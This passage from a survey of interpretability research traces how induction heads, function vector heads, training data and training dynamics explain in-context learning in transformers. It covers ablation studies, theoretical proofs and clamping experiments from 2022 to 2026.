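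The additions made induction heads more active but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. Among models with a billion parameters, the one trained on the best mixture scored 24.3 percent on standard tests, compared with 24.2 percent for the one trained only on natural text. The natural-text model did best on simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the next item. These scores are too low to rule out a benefit in more capable models, but they provide no evidence that extra induction speeds up the rest of in-context learning.

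Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer. This harmed few-shot learning more than removing random heads did, and the relative loss was greatest in the models trained only on natural text. They attributed this to a difference in training: models trained on natural text rely on a few heads, while training on artificial sequences spreads the same work over many heads that can replace one another. A head's induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on it.

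### New architectures and finer distinctions in 2026

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's experiment on three new models in the 3-billion-parameter class. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. They grew the second from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating blocks of layers during training. The third was a looped model, which runs the text through the same eight middle layers twice.

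In all three models, function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. This confirms the earlier result in new models, two of which had unusual designs. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, both for few-shot tasks and for later tokens. Of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads, ten descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. How much induction heads explain in-context learning may therefore vary even among large models of the same size.

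Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which helps explain why the two measures disagree. After they removed 9 percent of heads, the harm from losing function vector heads rose early and then mostly levelled off, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing with position. For example, if removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the token-loss difference does not change. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.15, even though removing them does less total damage.

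In the ordinary model, the function vector heads still mattered more to the loss itself than the induction heads did, even late in the text. Anthropic's score counts only help that increases between two positions, so it favours induction heads.

The looped model shows the score's other weakness. Its predictions were still worse than the ordinary model's at the end of the text, but its token-loss difference was larger because it had started further behind. It did solve more maths problems than the ordinary model when the prompt contained worked examples, though the gap had nearly closed by eight examples.

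Other work from 2026 complicates the comparison between the two kinds of head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a test of eight small open models on completing copied sequences, a task that should suit induction heads well. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, setting the best induction head's output to zero lowered the in-context learning score by 1.41, while doing the same to the MLP layer at that depth lowered it by 2.16. This shows that a head can be necessary for copying without being sufficient, which was the difficulty Olsson and colleagues had anticipated for models with MLP layers. It does not show that MLP layers are mainly responsible for in-context learning, because an entire layer is much bigger than one head and zeroing is a crude method.

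*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads that respond to the labels in the examples work against the right answer. In three Pythia models, setting these heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. A group of function vector heads may therefore contain heads with opposite effects, and removing the whole group would show only their net effect. Yin and Steinhardt selected heads that made the right answer more likely, so their groups should contain fewer heads that work against it.

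### A contribution, but probably not the majority

Induction heads clearly contribute to in-context learning in models with up to 20 billion parameters. They help most with repeated text and with tasks where the answer is in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, they probably don't account for most in-context learning on few-shot tasks that need an answer that isn't in the prompt.

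However, Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning in terms of loss, and their hypothesis has more support under that definition. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden jump in the ordinary model's token-loss difference vanished. On all tokens, the HAPAX model's token-loss difference seemed to get worse during training. Both results suggest that copying produces the jump and most of the token-loss difference at a billion parameters, although the HAPAX model's decline may partly reflect its training against copying. In larger models, induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function vector heads do, but this doesn't show that induction heads account for most of it.

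The evidence supports only a weak form of the developmental claim. Some heads first perform induction and later encode tasks, but a model can learn such tasks without the phase change and with very little copying.

None of these researchers removed the induction heads as a group from a model with more than 20 billion parameters. The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in the largest models still depends on extrapolation from smaller ones, as it did in 2022.

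## How machine learning academics took up the findings

Testing the induction-heads hypothesis on ever larger models is expensive, so many academics interested in it trained small transformers on artificial tasks instead. There they could control the data, intervene in training and sometimes prove what would happen. They also used "induction heads" as the name of a task, in which the model must output, for every token, whatever followed the most recent earlier copy of that token.

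### What the training data reward

In May 2022, two months after the induction-heads paper, Chan, Santoro and colleagues released an influential study, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They asked why language models learn from context when nobody trains them to do so, and looked for the answer in the training data. Their work began independently of Anthropic's and cited neither of its papers.

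One team trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence showed eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels, which the team called in-weights learning. It could also use induction, finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label.

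To find out which method a model used, the team tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could learn only from the context, and on familiar characters that did not appear in the context, which it had to label from memory.

Models learned from context when the data were "bursty", meaning that the character to be labelled had already appeared several times in the same sequence. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 also helped, as did making memorising harder, for example by giving a character several possible labels. Most models ended up either learning from context or memorising. They did both when the frequencies of the characters followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, so that the second most common character was half as frequent as the most common, the third was a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly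 follow the same pattern.

The data explanation and the circuit explanation complement each other. An induction head is a mechanism by which a model can copy an answer from its context, and Chan and colleagues showed when training rewards a model for doing so. Copying helps only if the context contains a match and the model has not already memorised every answer. But Chan and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they did not show that induction heads caused it.

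In 2022, recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the context test, but this does not show that such networks are unable to learn from context, because they could have memorised the labels instead. In the 2016 recall experiments, the pairs changed with every string, so memorising them did not help, and a large enough LSTM made no errors.

### In-context learning that fades

Chan's team had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps and found that the ability to learn from context peaked and then disappeared. The model came to rely on memory instead, while the training loss kept falling. This was surprising because every training sequence contained the answer, so the model had no need to memorise anything.

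Deeper models did not keep the ability any better. Using more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The ability also declined when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA models, though the model still labeled isolated items and never saw real text.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers explained the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They tested the model on sequences with swapped labels. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The test sequence shows X with 25 and Y with 24, then presents X again for the model to label. A model that copies from context answers 25, and a model that relies on what it memorized in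 training answers 24. The model answered 25 early in training and 24 later.

The later model still needed the context. When the memorized label did not appear in the sequence, the model did little better than chance. It used its memory to select which label in the context to copy.

The second-layer heads that had acted as induction heads hardly changed during this switch, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. As a result, the position of each label no longer held a record of the drawing before it. A head can therefore stop performing induction when an earlier head changes, even if its own weights stay the same. This supports the Framework paper's warning that researchers can misunderstand a head if they study it alone.

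Singh and colleagues also found that the two methods helped each other. In-context learning emerged quickly only because the slower method was building the second layer that both needed. In-context learning lasted when the drawing in the context was identical to the one in the question.

Large language models show little sign of losing in-context learning in this way. The in-context learning score of Anthropic's models stayed about constant after the phase change, probably because ordinary text keeps introducing names and phrases that a model can't have memorised. The result matters more for small models that see the same data many times.

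### One step of gradient descent

Copying cannot produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as 6 when a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks about 3. In December 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a transformer can solve such problems by simulating gradient descent, the procedure people use to train neural networks, while it processes the prompt.

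For linear regression, the aim is to find a weight W such that y = Wx. With N examples, the loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

With the two pairs above, starting from W = 0 with η = 0.2, the first step gives ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for 3 rises from 0 to 3. A second step adds 0.5 to W and brings the prediction to 4.5.

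An attention head can make the same prediction without computing W. Let the query be the new input, 3, let the keys be the earlier inputs, 1 and 2, and let the values be their outputs, 2 and 4. The products of query and keys are 3 and 6. If the head leaves out the softmax and uses these products directly as weights, the sum of the values is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives 3, as before. In general, one step from W = 0 predicts

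(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

which is what this simplified "linear" attention computes. Further layers can carry out further steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights that would let a transformer simulate gradient descent. This did not show that training produces such a transformer, so they trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones worked out by hand. Deeper models did better than ordinary gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

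The work connects to induction heads because the calculation needs each xᵢ and its yᵢ at the same position, whereas text usually puts an input and its output at separate positions. The team trained a two-layer model on inputs and outputs given as separate tokens. Just before its performance jumped, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. The trained model matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, which suggests that the first layer joined each input to its output and the second did the learning.

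This first layer has much the same function as a previous-token head, although in the team's construction it moves information in the opposite direction, from an output to the input before it. The team called the finding preliminary and could train the model only when the first layer used softmax.

Induction is also a special case of the formula. If each x is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its token, then xᵢ · x is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise, so the sum keeps only the outputs that followed earlier copies of the current token. The fast-weight networks of 2016 do the same calculation, except that their old memories fade. Von Oswald's team said its work built heavily on the idea of fast weights.

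They also borrowed a term from AI safety, writing that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", a possibility for which Olsson and colleagues had reported no evidence. The optimisation here fits a line to a few points, which is very different from the feared case of a model pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. The evidence is strong for linear attention on linear regression and weaker for ordinary attention, and the team expected this mechanism to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

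### A proof that one layer is not enough

The Framework paper explained why a single head cannot perform induction, but left open whether many heads in one layer could do it another way. In August 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer would need to be very large to do so.

The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision for each number. If it solves the induction heads task on every sequence of length n, even with an alphabet of only three symbols, then

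hmp = Ω(n)

For a one-layer model, the product of h, m and p must grow at least in proportion to n, the length of the text. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed, and p only has to grow with the logarithm of n. Doubling the length of a long text therefore doubles the minimum size of the one-layer model but adds only a few bits to the precision the two-layer model needs.

The proof treats the transformer as a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number i and wants to know Alice's i-th bit. Alice can send Bob one message, and Bob cannot reply. Since she doesn't know which bit he wants, she has to send at least k bits to be sure he can work it out.

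Now they write a sequence together. In front of each of Alice's bits, Bob puts a question mark if it is the bit he wants and a 0 if it is not. They add one more question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

A model that solves the induction heads task finds the earlier question mark and outputs the symbol after it, 0, which is the bit Bob wants.

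A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. In a one-layer model, the key and value at a position depend only on the symbol there and its place in the sequence, so Alice can compute the contribution of her own symbols without knowing Bob's. For each head, she sends him their weighted average and their total weight, which takes about mp bits, or hmp bits for all the heads. Bob adds his own symbols' contribution and computes the answer. But Alice must send at least k bits, and k is about half of n, so hmp has to grow at least as fast as n.

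The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the vector at one of Alice's positions may already contain information about Bob's symbol just before it, so Alice can't compute her part alone. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't apply to one-layer models with smeared keys, so it is consistent with Anthropic's results for those models.

Sanford and colleagues gave the Framework paper's observation much stronger support, but their theorem concerns how the required hmp grows with the length of the text, and little follows from it about any particular model. A layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision has an hmp of 147,456, far more than the 512 tokens in Anthropic's samples. The theorem therefore may not rule out such a layer performing induction on texts of that length. The finding that trained one-layer models did not learn induction still rests on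 experiments.

Other theorists studied what two-layer transformers can do. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) includes a proof that one head in each layer is enough for basic induction, without MLP layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. Earlier constructions with one head per layer had used three layers for this. Redwood Research had found that induction heads in trained models match up to three tokens, so the extension brings the theory closer to those models. By October 2025, *The Transformer Cookbook*, a guide to building transformers by hand, included the induction head as a worked example.

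### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

These proofs show what a transformer can represent, but they don't explain why training finds the circuit so suddenly. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, researchers from University College London and Google DeepMind studied that question with an experiment inspired by optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to switch particular brain cells on and off. Throughout training, they fixed some of a model's internal signals at the values those signals would have if part of the circuit already worked, a method they called clamping.

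Their models had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each training sequence contained two labelled Omniglot characters, and the model then had to give the label of one of them. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them was useless. At first the model learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, and its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. Then the loss dropped sharply, induction heads formed and accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

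The team suspected that several parts were delaying one another's learning. A simplified version of their toy model shows how that can happen. Training has to make the product abc equal 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², so a grows at a rate of (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, some 90 times faster. The loss therefore falls smoothly when only one number has to grow, but stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly when all three have to grow together.

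The researchers used this as a test, clamping parts of the circuit until the plateau disappeared. They ran it on a model with a single induction head:

- With nothing clamped, the sudden drop took about 200,000 training steps.
- With a perfect previous-token attention pattern supplied, little changed.
- With the whole first layer supplied, the drop took about 75,000 steps but was still sudden.
- With the entire matching operation supplied, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly.
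- With copying supplied instead, a short plateau and a quick drop remained, and these largely disappeared when the first layer was supplied too.

They concluded that the phase change comes from the interaction of three parts: the first layer, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label. Most earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. More characters in the data slowed the learning of matching but did not affect copying, while more labels slowed the learning of copying but did not affect matching.

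This experiment is better evidence about cause than snapshots from training, because the researchers changed one part and watched what happened to the rest. It also makes somewhat more concrete Olsson and colleagues' worry that the phase change might be when a model learns to compose its layers. Both composition and copying contributed to the difficulty here. The experiment can't show whether other kinds of composition appear at the same moment in a large model, since the task rewards only induction.

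Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads from the full model hardly mattered, except that accuracy fell to about 98 percent without the strongest. The strongest head alone also reached about 98 percent. Researchers who delete heads one at a time, as Anthropic had done, can therefore underestimate the importance of heads that do the same work as others. Models trained with only one second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

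### Proofs about how the circuit forms

Theorists went on to analyse training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, from a group at ETH Zürich, proves that in a simplified two-layer model, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In experiments, the weights had grown large along only three of these directions by the end of training, one for each of the three parts that the clamping study had identified.

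The group then proved that the three parts appear in the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them. Before training, the attention layers average everything in the context. That average contains the right label, mixed with all the others, so the output weights learn first, using this average. Training then pushes the second layer to pick out the right label. Once it does, training strongly pushes the first layer to link each label cleanly to the item before it.

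With N labelled items in the context, the output weights take training time proportional to N to form, and the whole circuit takes time proportional to N². The group suggested that burstiness might help because repeated items lie closer together, which effectively shortens the context. This would connect the data explanation to the circuit, but they have not tested it. The proof of the order and timing assumes that only the three relevant quantities can change, that they start at zero and that the model sees the whole distribution of data at every step.

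In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) applied physicists' stricter standard for a phase transition to the copying step in the first layer. They calculated whether a given amount of training data favours attending equally to the whole context or only to the previous token. With softmax, the favoured pattern jumps from one to the other at about 300 training sequences in their example, as water turns to steam at a particular temperature. With linear attention, the model first attends to the whole context, then shifts gradually towards the previous token.

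Lavie and colleagues checked the prediction with ordinary training and saw the same difference. This supports the claim that the abruptness is real and not just a product of measurement. But the jump occurs as the amount of data increases, whereas Anthropic had seen a jump during one training run. The team also studied only half of the circuit, in a model trained directly to copy.

Which circuit forms may depend on chance. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes 12 training runs of a three-layer model that differed only in their random starting point. Three induction circuits competed, and the one that prevailed varied between runs. Like the second mechanism in GPT-2, this result is a reason not to infer a model's circuit from its behaviour.

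### Sudden changes in BERT

NLP researchers also studied abrupt changes in BERT, a model that people used in practice and that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. For *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia and books. They cited the induction head as an example of a structure that emerges at a phase change, and asked whether the grammatical heads that Clark and colleagues had catalogued in BERT in 2019 emerge in the same way. The approach also had roots in NLP, since one of the researchers, Naomi Saphra, had been studying since 2019 how language models change during training.

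BERT's loss dropped steeply over a period of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, attention heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words. Shortly afterwards, the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

To find out whether the heads mattered, the team added a term to the training loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ (attention between grammatically related words)

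A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, ordinary BERT had a loss of 1.77 and a BLiMP score of 0.74. Suppressing the attention throughout training raised the loss to 2.02 and lowered the score to 0.67. Rewarding it throughout raised the loss to 2.39 and left the score at 0.74. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave the best loss, 1.75, but this small advantage faded with longer training.

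Chen and colleagues pointed out that deleting a head from a trained model shows only that the model now depends on it. The head might be left over from an earlier stage of training and too entangled with the rest of the model to remove safely. Intervening during training can show whether the model needed the structure to learn. Their penalty on attention between grammatically related words is imprecise, because that attention may serve purposes other than grammar. Still, the experiment shows that sudden internal changes can matter in a full-sized model trained on real text. Those changes involved grammar, so the study provides no evidence about induction heads themselves.

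### From artificial tasks back to text

Researchers have also continued to study induction heads in natural text, alongside the theoretical work. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when the heads form, and that model size makes no difference. This agrees with Anthropic's observation that the phase change comes at a similar point in models of very different sizes. The paper also found that whether the heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably the second token follows the first. This supports the idea behind the Omniglot experiments, that repetition in the data leads models to learn from context.

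Some parts of the theory are now routine. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how a two-layer model learns to explore a network of connected points. It concentrates on the second layer because the first, which copies information from the preceding token, is already "well studied".

Theorists have been less careful with the hypothesis about large models. *What One Cannot, Two Can* says it is well known that in-context learning emerges because of induction heads, although Yin and Steinhardt had cast doubt on this earlier the same year. The paper's theorem doesn't depend on this claim, but readers who learn about induction heads from such papers could easily think the question is settled. A proof about the induction heads task can't settle it, because the only thing to learn from the context in that task is what to copy.
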